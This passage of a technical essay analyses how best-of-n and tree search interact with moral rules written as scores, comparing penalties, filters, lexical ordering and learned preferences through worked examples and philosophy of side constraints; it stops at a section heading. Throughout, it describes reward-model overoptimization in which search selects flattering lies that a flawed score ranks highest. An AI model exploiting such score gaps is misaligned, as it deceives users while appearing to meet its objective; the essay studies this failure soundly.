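# Search at inference time and moral rules written as scores: best-of-n, tree search and overoptimization

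## What policies, scores and search are

Inference-time search is a way to get better outputs from a trained AI model without changing its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. A program uses the model to generate many candidate outputs, gives each a numerical score and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers use this technique to raise accuracy on mathematics and programming problems and to pick more helpful chat replies.

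The numbers come from a score that somebody wrote or trained. If the system is supposed to follow a moral rule, such as not lying to the person asking, someone has to build the rule into the score or the procedure around it. The search then looks for the reply that scores highest under the rule as written. A model can follow the rule in nearly all of its ordinary replies even when the highest-scoring reply available breaks it.

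### Policies and scores

A policy maps each situation to probabilities over possible actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, gives a thermostat as an example: its policy switches the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and probability 0 otherwise. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole reply. The model writes the reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model answers the same prompt a thousand times, it will give some replies often and others once or never, and its "habits" here are these frequencies.

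The reference policy is the policy a search draws its candidates from. It has usually been trained already, and that training may have made it helpful and mostly honest. Some behavior that seems to follow from a rule in the score can therefore come from the earlier training instead.

A scoring function is any rule that assigns a number to an output, and the search looks for outputs with high numbers. It can be as simple as counting the software tests that a program passes. When no such check exists, developers usually train a reward model. People compare pairs of whole outputs and choose the one they prefer, and a network learns to give the preferred output the higher score. A value function scores unfinished outputs. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* describes it as the expected cumulative reward from a given state onwards, which for a half-written reply is the expected score of the finished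 reply.

Each of these numbers is a substitute for what people care about. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the helpfulness of a response and the accuracy of a claim as examples of real objectives. Both take careful human checking, so the company trains a reward model and optimizes its predictions instead. The proxy score is the number that the search optimizes, and the true score is the quality or rule compliance that this number stands for.

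Because the true score is expensive to collect, researchers who want to compare it with a proxy score often construct an artificial true score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, and could then compute both scores for any output. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter judge. Both experiments measure general preference rather than compliance with a moral rule, so applying their results to a moral rule takes a further argument.

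A proxy can be accurate on average and still badly overrate the replies that a search selects. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's error as the average squared gap between proxy and true score over replies drawn from the reference policy. Suppose the proxy is perfect except on one reply in ten thousand, which it overrates by a full point. The average squared error is then only 0.0001. But a search through ten thousand candidates has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such reply, and it will return that reply if the extra point gives it the highest score.

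Strong search selects from the upper tail, the rare outputs with the highest scores. The optimum is the highest-scoring output the search could reach. If the proxy and the true score disagree in the upper tail, the proxy's optimum can be a poor output. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the true score falls.

### Best-of-n and tree search

The simplest search method is best-of-n, also known as rejection sampling or reranking. It has four steps:

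1. Choose a prompt, a reference policy, a scoring function and a number n.
2. Draw n outputs independently from the reference policy.
3. Compute the score of each output.
4. Return the output with the highest score and discard the others.

Best-of-n can compete with much more elaborate methods. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, taking the best of 64 attempts beat the version trained with reinforcement learning (adjusting the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely). OpenAI suggests this may be because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites. Even taking the best of four gave a significant gain in human preference. The drawback is that every question takes more computation, because the model has to generate all the attempts each time.

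Tree search builds an output or a plan step by step. At each step, it tries several continuations, uses a value function to estimate how well each will turn out, and devotes more computation to the branches with higher estimates. Because it can drop a poor beginning early and extend a good one, it can find sequences of steps that the policy would almost never produce in a single run.

### Measuring how far selection has moved the outputs

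Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the reference policy. To calculate it, one divides the probability that the search returns each output by the probability that the policy produces it, takes the logarithm, and averages over the outputs the search returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if selection leaves the probabilities unchanged.

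Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through a case with only two possible outputs. The policy gives each with probability one half, and the score prefers one of them. Best-of-2 returns the worse output only when both draws are the worse one, which happens a quarter of the time, so the better output now appears with probability 0.75. The divergence is

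0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

With four draws, the search returns the better output 15 times in 16, and the divergence is about 0.46 nats. The divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the value it would have if the search always returned the better output.

OpenAI interprets larger divergences by considering a policy that is sampled until an output lands in a chosen subset. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that one draw lands there. Restricting the policy to its top 1% of outputs therefore gives a divergence of about 4.6 nats, and restricting it to its top 0.1% gives about 6.9. For best-of-n, the divergence grows at most roughly with the logarithm of n, so even a large number of draws shifts the outputs only modestly by this measure.

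A modest KL divergence can matter a great deal for a moral rule. If a policy lies in 1% of its replies and selection raises this to 10%, without changing the mix of replies within the honest or the lying group, the divergence is about 0.14 nats, nearly the same as for the best of two in the example above. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods.

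### Direct and amortized optimization

Best-of-n and tree search are forms of direct optimization. When a new case arrives, the system searches for an output with a high score for that case. In amortized optimization, developers train a network on many cases in advance, and the network then produces an output for each new case in a single run, without using the score. It is called "amortized" because the computation used in training is spread over all the later uses.

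Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the familiar amortized method for language models. In the standard objective that Lambert describes, the developer adjusts the weights to maximize the average reward minus a coefficient β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less freely it can change to increase reward.

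Beirami and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective. It multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by e raised to the power of the output's reward divided by β, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Ideal training thus shifts probability towards high scores, as best-of-n does, and with a very small β it would put nearly all of it on the highest-scoring output. Actual training only approximates this solution, because it uses a limited number of prompts and sampled replies, and the network has to generalize from those to prompts it was not trained on.

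Most real systems mix the two. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo search a tree of moves, using a trained policy to propose moves and a trained value function to score positions. Developers of language models often train the model on the results of a search. By Lambert's account, the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ran reinforcement learning nearly to convergence, used rejection sampling on the resulting model to build a dataset of about 800,000 examples, and then trained on that dataset. The finished model answers in one pass, but it learned partly from examples selected by search. Even plain best-of-n samples from a policy that has already been trained, and that training may have used a similar score.

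### One draw and unlimited draws

The question is what happens to a moral rule written as a score when the search examines more candidates. The weights and the score stay fixed, so the same output always gets the same number. Aouad and colleagues ran an experiment of this form for general preferences. They drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts from one unchanging policy and varied how many candidates each reward model could choose among.

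At n = 1 there is only one reply, so the score has no influence on the output. A policy that lies in one reply out of a hundred will do so whether the score penalizes lies, ignores them or rewards them. A test that samples each prompt once therefore measures only the policy's behavior, not whether the score expresses the rule correctly.

As n grows, best-of-n becomes more likely to return the top-scoring output. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probability of returning each output, assuming a finite set of outputs and no tied scores. It is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than that output, raised to the power n, minus the probability that a single draw scores strictly lower, also raised to the power n. For the top-scoring output the first term is 1, so if the policy produces it with probability p, best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For every other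 output, both terms shrink towards zero as n grows.

Suppose that the top-scoring reply is a lie with p = 1%. The table gives the chance that the search returns it.

| Candidates examined (n) | Chance of returning the top-scoring reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

The same arithmetic applies if the top-scoring reply is honest. A policy that often lies will then return an honest reply almost every time, given enough draws. The result depends on which reply scores highest. How often the policy would produce that reply on its own affects only the number of draws needed.

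Search can only find replies that the policy can produce, since no number of draws will turn up an output of probability zero. Huang and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree, which they call coverage. To measure it, they take a better policy, divide the probability it gives each reply by the probability the reference policy gives that reply, and average this ratio over the better policy's replies. If the better policy always gives one particular reply, and the reference policy gives that reply with probability p, the ratio is 1/p. That is a hundred for a reply that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, and a million for one that it gives once in a million draws. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, but the highest-scoring text it could write may be too unlikely for any practical search to find. A practical search stops somewhere between the model's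 usual replies and that optimum.

### The claim

An encoding is the form a moral rule takes in the score. A developer might subtract points from a lying reply, or remove lying replies before ranking the rest. The claim to be tested is that search reveals more than training does about which encoding the developer chose and whether it has gaps.

If a system samples only one reply, the same policy behaves identically under each developer's score, because neither score has affected the choice. With a thousand candidates, the two scores may select different replies if some lie scores well enough to make up for the points it loses. A trained model, by contrast, answers from habits that come partly from its examples, and those habits may keep it from exploiting a gap in the score that no training reply happened to hit. Some writers on AI safety consider direct optimizers more dangerous than trained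 models, arguing that enough computing power can take a direct optimizer far from anything it did before.

Two findings would count against the claim. Training that optimizes the same score equally hard might uncover the same gaps, in which case exposing them would depend on the amount of optimization and little on whether it happens before or after deployment. Training might also reach gaps that search misses. Best-of-n, as Gao and colleagues describe it, searches very locally around the initial policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced. An output too rare at first for any practical search to find can therefore become common by the end of training.

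## Ways to write a moral rule as a score

A developer who wants a model not to lie can subtract points from lying replies (a penalty), discard them before ranking the rest (a filter), or rank every honest reply above every lying one and use the task score only to break ties (lexical ordering). The developer can also train a reward model on people's comparisons and rely on those people's dislike of lies (a learned preference). These encodings can agree on almost every reply the model ordinarily writes and still rank different replies first.

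### The three-reply example

Suppose a model answers a prompt with one of three replies. The rule is "do not lie", and the task score measures how well the reply pleases the user, so a flattering lie can score highly.

| Reply | Probability | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest reply | 0.989 | 1 |
| Excellent honest reply | 0.01 | 3 |
| Lying reply | 0.001 | 8 |

With no rule in the score, the lie is the optimum. Each encoding changes the lie's position in a different way.

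| Encoding | Ordinary | Excellent | Lie | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Lie |
| Penalty of 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Excellent reply |
| Exact filter | 1 | 3 | removed | Excellent reply |
| Lexical ordering | honest, 1 | honest, 3 | lying, 8 | Excellent reply |

The excellent reply beats the lie only if the penalty for lying is more than 5 points. A penalty of 6 still leaves the lie one point above the ordinary reply, so the search will return the lie if a batch of candidates contains one and no excellent reply. The penalty has to be more than 7 to put the lie below both honest replies.

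The filter and lexical ordering pick the same candidate unless every candidate is a lie. In that case, lexical ordering returns the highest-scoring lie. The filter returns nothing, so the developer has to decide whether the system should refuse, draw new candidates or message a human.

These encodings behave the same when only one reply is drawn, except that the filter rejects the reply in the one case in a thousand where it is a lie. A developer who samples one reply to each of a hundred such prompts has a 90% chance of seeing no lies.

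### A penalty sets a price

The lie in the example breaks the rule for certain. Many acts only risk breaking one: an assistant that forwards a file without opening it may or may not disclose someone's private data. Let g be the task score that such an act is expected to gain over the best act that carries no risk, let e be the probability that it breaks the rule, and let M be the penalty. The act then changes the expected score by

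g − eM.

A search that maximizes the expected score avoids the act only if the penalty M exceeds g/e. For the lie, g is 8 − 3 = 5 and e is 1, so the threshold is 5. If an act gained the same 5 points with a 1% risk of a violation, the penalty would have to exceed 500. At a risk of one in a million, it would have to exceed 5 million.

In *SARC*, a proposal for enforcing legal obligations on AI agents while they run, Besanson (2026) uses similar arithmetic to argue that penalties can't replace hard constraints, because in some settings no finite penalty can guarantee that every reward-maximizing policy obeys the constraint. In the supporting example, a safe action earns a reward of 0. A risky action earns G with probability 1 − ε and breaks the rule with probability ε, which brings a penalty of M. Its expected return is (1 − ε)G − εM, which is positive whenever ε is smaller than G/(G + M).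 With G = 5 and M = 500, the risky action has the higher expected return whenever ε is below about 0.99%. For any finite M, a small enough ε makes the risky action the higher-scoring choice.

The algebra is right, but Besanson's conclusion depends on fixing the penalty first and then picking a risk small enough to make that penalty insufficient. If the developer knows the risk first, a finite penalty can encode the constraint. With G = 5 and ε = 0.1%, for example, any M above 4,995 makes the safe action optimal. A single finite penalty fails to cover every case only if the ratio of gain to risk, g/e, has no upper limit, which requires either unbounded gains or arbitrarily small risks. Even with arbitrarily small risks, one penalty covers every case if the gains shrink in proportion, because g/e then stays the same.

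*SARC* concedes much of this in a note on the scope of its example. It says it is not claiming that reward functions can never represent a constraint, and that the failure arises when violations are improbable enough relative to their payoff.

When a search compares finished replies using a reliable yes-or-no check for lies, e is always 0 or 1. If task scores run from 0 to 10, a penalty of 11 puts every lie below every honest reply, which gives the same order as lexical ordering.

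In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved a general result in favour of penalties. They studied controllers for systems such as robots, with bounded rewards and deterministic dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Some states count as failures. Others lead to failure whatever the controller does, as when a car is too close to a wall to stop in time. The controller must earn as much reward as possible while staying in states from which it can avoid failure for ever.

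They showed that a large enough finite penalty on failure always makes the optimal controller both safe and as good at the task as any safe controller can be. Besanson's example depends on tiny probabilities, which don't arise in a deterministic system because each course of action either ends in failure or does not.

The size of the penalty still matters, and Massiani and colleagues say that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. It depends on the rewards, the dynamics and the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards and penalties. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a failure twenty steps away counts for only 12% of its nominal penalty, so a penalty of 100 deters no more than an immediate loss of 12. Choosing an enormous penalty to be safe can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems in training. A search that ranks finished replies avoids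 these training problems because it only compares numbers.

The weakness of a penalty is therefore that the developer may misjudge g and e. In the three-reply example, a developer who had seen only the two honest replies would know of task scores from 1 to 3. A penalty of 4 would look severe because it exceeds both scores. It fails because the violation that raises the task score most is also the rarest reply, and the developer had to set the penalty before seeing it.

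### Filters and acts that might break the rule

A filter removes any reply it detects as a lie, whatever the reply's task score, so there is no need to set a penalty for lying. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) applies the same idea to whole policies. The reward describes the agent's mission, a logical formula states the norm, and the algorithm looks for the highest-reward policy among those that satisfy the formula.

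Their example is a home-care robot that has to remind someone to take medication, help with a shower and make breakfast. The fastest order may clash with the expectation that breakfast follows the shower and that medication follows breakfast, except on fasting days. They argue that a reward for speed is easy to write, but one that balances all these duties and permissions is hard to get right. The separation doesn't make the optimization easy, and their algorithm is guaranteed to find only a local optimum, a policy that it can't improve by small changes. A better permitted policy may exist.

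A filter doesn't require choosing the size of a penalty, but it does require a test for violations, which can be difficult to get right. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, an agent with a check before each action committed no hard violations when the checks were exact. But as *SARC* notes, a filter enforces the wrong rule if its test misses a class of harmful actions. A filter for lies permits whatever its definition of a lie leaves out, and imperfect detection adds further errors.

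Philosophers have asked what an absolute prohibition requires when nobody knows whether an act falls under it. Smith and Jackson (2006) raised the problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, using a case that *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) also discusses. A skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. Shooting the skier is the only way to save them, but nobody is sure whether the skier means to kill. The shot would stop a murderer if the skier does, but otherwise it would kill an innocent person, which the absolute rule forbids.

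The usual way to apply a moral rule under uncertainty is to set a threshold and forbid an act once the probability of a violation is high enough. Almost every act carries some chance of a violation, so a filter that rejected any chance at all would let almost nothing through. A rule that required complete certainty would almost never apply, because violations are rarely certain.

Smith and Jackson object that thresholds give inconsistent answers when acts combine. Suppose the rule permits shooting if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10%, and there are two skiers on separate slopes, each with an 8% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shot. But if the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

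A defender of thresholds can answer that the prohibition protects individuals. Each skier has a claim against being shot, each claim has an 8% risk of being violated, and no third person bears the combined risk. On this view, two acts can each be permissible even though the rule would forbid them if they were treated as one act.

That answer is less useful to a developer who cares how many lies a system tells in total. If a filter passes every reply with an estimated risk of lying below 1%, a hundred replies at 0.9% each have about a 60% chance of including at least one lie, assuming the risks are independent. To limit the total, the developer has to lower the threshold as the number of replies grows, or set a limit on the combined risk of all the replies.

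The developer could instead subtract from each reply's score an amount proportional to its risk, as the expected penalty eM does. Independent risks then add up with no jump at a threshold. But the rule is no longer absolute, because a large enough gain can outweigh any given risk.

### Lexical ordering

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out when a single number can't express a priority for safety. They begin with a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If someone's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, each outcome can be given a number such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. One condition is continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

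Shakerinava and colleagues add an outcome so bad that any gamble with a chance of it, however small, is worse than every gamble without it. They call this condition Safety First. It contradicts continuity, which requires some gamble between a good outcome and the terrible one to be exactly as good as a mediocre but safe outcome. Under Safety First no such gamble exists, because the gamble is worse than the mediocre outcome if the terrible one has any chance of happening, and better if it has none.

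Preferences of this kind need two numbers. The first depends on the probability of staying safe, and the second on the value of the safe outcomes. The second matters only when two plans tie on the first, so a plan that is 99.99991% safe and scores 1 beats a plan that is 99.9999% safe and scores 1,000.

They illustrate this with a four-step planning problem in which leaving certain states carries a 10% risk of an unsafe event. From one state, the agent goes left because that route is safer, even though it gives up a high reward on the right. From another, both routes are equally safe, so it goes right for the larger reward. An agent given only a single number for each route, combining safety and reward, could not always follow this rule.

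An infinite penalty can rank acts differently from a lexical ordering. If every available act carries some risk of breaking the rule, an infinite penalty makes all their expected scores minus infinity, so a 1% risk ties with a 99% risk. Lexical ordering still ranks the 1% risk first. Both methods can let low-probability, high-stakes considerations dominate a decision, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes as a problem for consequentialists and their opponents alike.

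Estimated risks make the problem worse in practice. Suppose a checker gives the ordinary reply a 1.0% chance of being a lie, the excellent reply 1.1% and the lie 90%. Lexical ordering then returns the ordinary reply, which scores 2 points lower on the task, because its estimated risk is 0.1 percentage points lower. That difference may be only noise in the checker. Ties between continuous estimates are rare, so with many candidates the task score has almost no influence. The search then selects for the lowest estimated risk, which may favour vague replies or ones whose risk the checker underestimates.

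Rounding the risks to whole percentages would restore the tie between 1.0% and 1.1%, so the excellent reply would win. But 1.4% and 1.6% would still count as different, because they round to 1% and 2%. An earlier algorithm by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, which Shakerinava and colleagues cite, instead allows each objective some slack. Both methods again require someone to choose a tolerance, and both allow a small increase in risk in exchange for a higher task score.

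Shakerinava and colleagues also compare lexical ordering with two alternatives. In all three methods, C is a cost to keep low and R is a risk:

- The constraint method minimizes C among plans with R no greater than a limit δ.
- The penalty method minimizes C + λR, where λ is the price of a unit of risk.
- The lexical method minimizes R first and then C.

In their example, an unsafe region lies between the start of a path and its target. C is the length of the path, and R is the length of the part inside the region. The lexical method gives a path around the region, while the penalty method gives one through it because that path is shorter. The constraint method can give either path, depending on δ, and gives the same path as the lexical method when δ is zero.

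The drawing shows the result for one penalty weight λ, and a higher λ can change it. Suppose the unsafe region is a disc and R is the length of path inside it. Going around the edge is at most π/2 times as long as cutting straight across, so any λ above π/2 − 1, or about 0.57, gives the detour a better score. The penalty method then keeps the path outside the disc, as the lexical method does. Shakerinava and colleagues say that a simpler single-number reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. Lexical ordering sets a priority that holds even when the environment is unknown.

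A lexical ordering also avoids two odd features of constraints with a positive limit. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that optimal policies under such constraints may need to randomize, and that the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. To see why randomizing can help, suppose the limit on risk is 5%, an act with no risk scores 1, and an act with a 10% risk scores 3. The best policy is to choose between them with a fair coin toss, which gives an average risk of exactly 5% and an average score of 2. In the lexical setting, under mild assumptions, there is always an optimal policy that takes one definite action in each state and is best from every starting state.

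They recommend this only for objectives that nobody should trade off, and they grant that such objectives may be uncommon. "Do not lie" may be one for some developers. But a developer who would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of a false statement in exchange for urgent medical information does not have a lexical preference against lying.

### Learned preferences

When a reward model learns a moral rule from people's comparisons of replies, it penalizes lying even though nobody has specified a penalty. The penalty is the amount by which a lying reply scores below an honest reply of the same quality. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model for comparisons, people choose the higher-scoring of two replies with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in points. If people choose the honest reply over an equally good lying one 90% of the time, the fitted penalty is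 ln 9, or about 2.2 points.

Suppose the reward model measures quality on the same scale as the three-reply example. A penalty of 2.2 lowers the lie's score from 8 to 5.8, so the lie still scores highest even though nine people in ten rejected it in a fair comparison. The penalty would exceed 5 only if people rejected such lies more than 99.3% of the time. If they always rejected them, we could tell from the comparisons only that the penalty is large, and details of the training would determine its size.

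People also have to notice the lie. If they can't tell it from an honest reply, the score doesn't penalize it, and if they find the lie more reassuring than the truth, the score can reward it. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, describe the general problem as compression. Someone may prefer a reply because it is more truthful, more cautious, more polite or just shorter, but the training data usually record only the choice. The model can then learn what people prefer on average without learning what should happen when truth and comfort conflict.

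The penalty is least certain for unusual outputs. If a developer collects 10,000 comparisons between pairs of replies drawn from the policy in the example, the 20,000 replies will include about 20 lies. The lies that people noticed are the only direct evidence of how large the penalty for a lie should be. The network has to extrapolate to score a different kind of lie, and a strong search selects from these rare outputs.

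Zhou and colleagues accept single-number scores when the objectives are measurable, comparable, stable across contexts and legitimately open to trade-offs. Code with good tests often comes close to meeting these conditions. They argue that a system should treat some requirements as constraints, so that helpfulness does not excuse a privacy violation and a false answer earns no reward for comforting someone.

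Learned preferences handle context better than hand-written rules. People can recognize that a false sentence in a novel isn't a lie and that a literally true sentence can deceive, while a written definition may get both cases wrong. Zhou and colleagues make the related point that the boundaries of words such as "honest" and "safe" vary between domains. A developer can therefore use people's judgments to decide whether a reply is a lie, and use a filter or lexical ordering instead of learned preferences to decide how much a lie counts against the reply.

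### Whose violations count

Each of these encodings also needs a decision about which lies to count. For a single reply, the only lie to count is the model's own. But an agent that carries out a plan may be able to prevent several lies by telling one. A score that counts everyone's lies would then favor telling it, even though the rule "do not lie" forbids it.

The best-known discussion is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which treats rights as side constraints, or limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* explain the difference between a constraint and a goal with the example of a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. If rights set a goal of minimizing innocent deaths, refusing to kill would be irrational. On Nozick's view, the sheriff must not kill. He may save the others by permissible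 means, but the constraint does not require him to. His duties do not conflict, because only his own killing would break the constraint.

According to Essential Scholars (2022), Nozick's reason for this is that people can form a plan for their lives and act on it. Side constraints protect that capacity by ruling out the use of one person as a means to other people's ends. A score that adds up violations leaves out this protection, because it lets one person's gain offset another's loss.

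The difference is easy to write into a score. Suppose an agent can prevent two lies by telling one now, and every lie that counts lowers the score by 6 points.

| Lies that count | The two others would be told by other people | The two others would be the agent's own, later |
|---|---|---|
| All lies by anyone | Lie: −6 beats −12 | Lie: −6 beats −12 |
| The agent's own lies, at any time | Do not lie: 0 beats −6 | Lie: −6 beats −12 |
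| The agent's lie now | Do not lie: 0 beats −6 | Do not lie: 0 beats −6 |

Only the last row matches a rule that forbids the present act no matter what that act would prevent. A larger penalty doesn't change any entry, because it multiplies both sides of each comparison. Lexical ordering doesn't guarantee such a rule either. If its first number counts everyone's lies, the agent will lie to reduce that total, and will give this absolute priority over its task.

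Philosophers disagree about whether a ranking of outcomes can capture a side constraint. To "consequentialize" a moral theory is to rank outcomes so that choosing the best one always gives the theory's verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who could break one promise to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Two broken promises seem worse than one, so Abe should break his if everyone shares the same ranking. The usual solution is to let the ranking depend on the agent. Abe then ranks the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the other, because he has a special responsibility for his own promises, while a bystander may rank them the other way.

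One can do the same for many theories by ranking the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. Nozick objected that such devices are gimmicks. James Dreier, who defends them, accepts that the original theory and the ranking are merely different notations for one moral view, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Douglas Portmore, another defender, wants the ranking to be believable in its own right. His approach is to revise judgments about acts and about which outcomes an agent should prefer until they fit together, giving up some verdicts if necessary.

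Critics also say that the ranking gets the explanation backwards, since Abe should prefer keeping his promise because breaking it is wrong. This objection matters for a theory of ethics, but a developer mainly needs the right verdicts. Seth Lazar defends consequentializing on similar practical grounds, because it lets him apply decision theory to duties when information is incomplete. But the recipe shows only that a suitable score exists for a given set of verdicts. The developer still has to work out the verdict on every output that a search might find.

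*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) argues that some theories can't be consequentialized. Its definition of consequentialism requires agent neutrality, or one ranking for all agents, and rules out moral dilemmas in which every available act is wrong. The first requirement is contested. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* (Howard) argues that even agent-neutral value is consistent with constraints on an agent's own acts, and *Agent-neutral deontology* (Dougherty 2011) argues that some versions of deontology are agent-neutral. The agent-neutrality requirement doesn't restrict a developer anyway, since a score can depend on who tells a lie.

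The point about dilemmas does apply to scores. Any finite set of numbers has a highest one, so a search that returns the top-scoring candidate will always return something, even if every candidate is a lie. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. Martin Peterson replies by ranking outcomes in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every act has a better alternative. Ordinary scores can't form such a circle, because no number can be greater than itself. A filter rejects all the candidates in this case, and the system can refuse to answer if the developer has made refusal the fallback. If the developer instead adds refusal to the candidates as one more honest reply, a penalty or lexical ordering can choose it too, but under a penalty the refusal has to score higher than the highest-scoring lie does after the deduction.

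## Best-of-n sampling and its measured overoptimization curves

In the three-reply example, the lie scores highest under a penalty of 4 points, and the excellent honest reply scores highest under a penalty of 6. With a single draw, the system lies once in a thousand prompts under either penalty, but the lying rates diverge as n grows. One can calculate exactly how fast they diverge for three replies, and several groups have measured the corresponding curves for real reward models.

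### How often best-of-n can return a rare reply

Best-of-n can return a reply only if it is among the n candidates. If the policy produces that reply with probability p, best-of-n returns it with probability at most np, because the chance that it appears at least once can't exceed the sum of its chances on each draw. The derivation doesn't involve the score, so the bound holds however badly the score is written. It also holds for a class of replies, such as all lies, if p is the probability of the class.

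The exact formula of Beirami and colleagues leads to the same bound. The formula is a difference between the nth powers of two probabilities that differ by p. Since the slope of xⁿ is at most n for x between 0 and 1, the result is at most np.

For a top-scoring reply, the bound is close to the true probability when np is small. If p = 0.1%, the bound is 1% at n = 10 and 10% at n = 100, while the true probabilities are 0.996% and 9.5%. At n = 1,000 the bound is 100%, so it provides no information.

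The bound is reassuring if the policy breaks the rule rarely enough. A policy that lies once in a million prompts will lie at most once in a thousand after best-of-1,000, under any score. But the developer has to know p, and drawing 3,000 replies without finding a lie rules out, at 95% confidence, only lying rates above about 0.1%.

### The three-reply example with more draws

With a penalty of 4, the search returns a lie whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With a penalty of 6, it returns a lie only if the batch contains a lie and no excellent reply. The batch has no excellent reply with probability 0.99ⁿ and only ordinary replies with probability 0.989ⁿ, so the search returns a lie with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.989ⁿ.

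| Candidates (n) | Lies under a penalty of 4 | Lies under a penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.003% |

A developer who tested both scores on a thousand prompts at n = 10 would expect about ten lies under one and nine under the other, too small a difference to tell them apart. At n = 1,000, the first system lies in most of its replies, while the second lies about once in 36,000 prompts, far less often than the policy does without search. More search therefore makes the system more honest if the highest-scoring reply obeys the rule, and less honest if it doesn't.

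In the column for a penalty of 6, lying rises from 0.1% to a maximum of about 3.5% near n = 95 before it falls, because a batch of that size often contains no excellent reply to outscore the lie. A developer who tested only n = 1, 10 and 100 would see only the increase and might wrongly conclude that the highest-scoring reply was a lie. A penalty above 7 removes the rise because the lie then ranks last. The search returns it only when every candidate is a lie, which happens once in a million prompts at n = 2.

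The example also shows overoptimization if we suppose that an honest reply is worth its task score to the developer and a lie is worth −2. With the penalty of 4, the average proxy score rises from 1.02 at n = 1 to 2.75 at n = 148 and 3.63 at n = 1,000. The average true score also starts at 1.02, peaks at about 1.92 near n = 148, returns to its starting level by about n = 500 and is below zero at n = 1,000.

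At the peak, the system lies in 14% of its replies. The average score is still high because excellent replies have become common, and their benefit outweighs the damage from the lies. The number of draws with the best average score can therefore be a bad choice for someone who cares mainly about the rule.

### How many nats best-of-n uses

Researchers usually plot these curves against KL divergence instead of n. The standard formula for this divergence comes from ranking the replies by score. Each reply has a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the policy's draws that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to land at any position, so its density is 1. The best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1 when n is large.

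The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the winning replies. The average of ln u for a winner is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Each additional nat requires almost three times as many draws.

The best of n draws has a higher proxy score than one fresh draw with probability n/(n + 1), since each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest. This win rate is 91% at n = 10. Beirami and colleagues show that ties can only lower it, and conclude that fewer than a thousand draws are enough for a very good balance between win rate and divergence.

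The formula treats positions as continuous, as if the policy never gave the same reply twice. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound on the divergence for real policies, which have a finite number of possible replies. If no reply has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. At n = 1,000, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats if no reply has a probability above about 5 in a billion. Long replies easily meet this condition, but one-word answers usually don't.

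The formula's error can be large when a few replies dominate. Under the penalty of 4, the divergence in the three-reply example is 5.4 nats at n = 1,000, while the formula gives 5.9. The actual divergence can never exceed −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats, which it reaches when the search always returns the lie. The formula's value keeps growing and is 10.0 nats at n = 60,000. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for this by using the policy's probability for the reply the search returned.

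### The first measured curves

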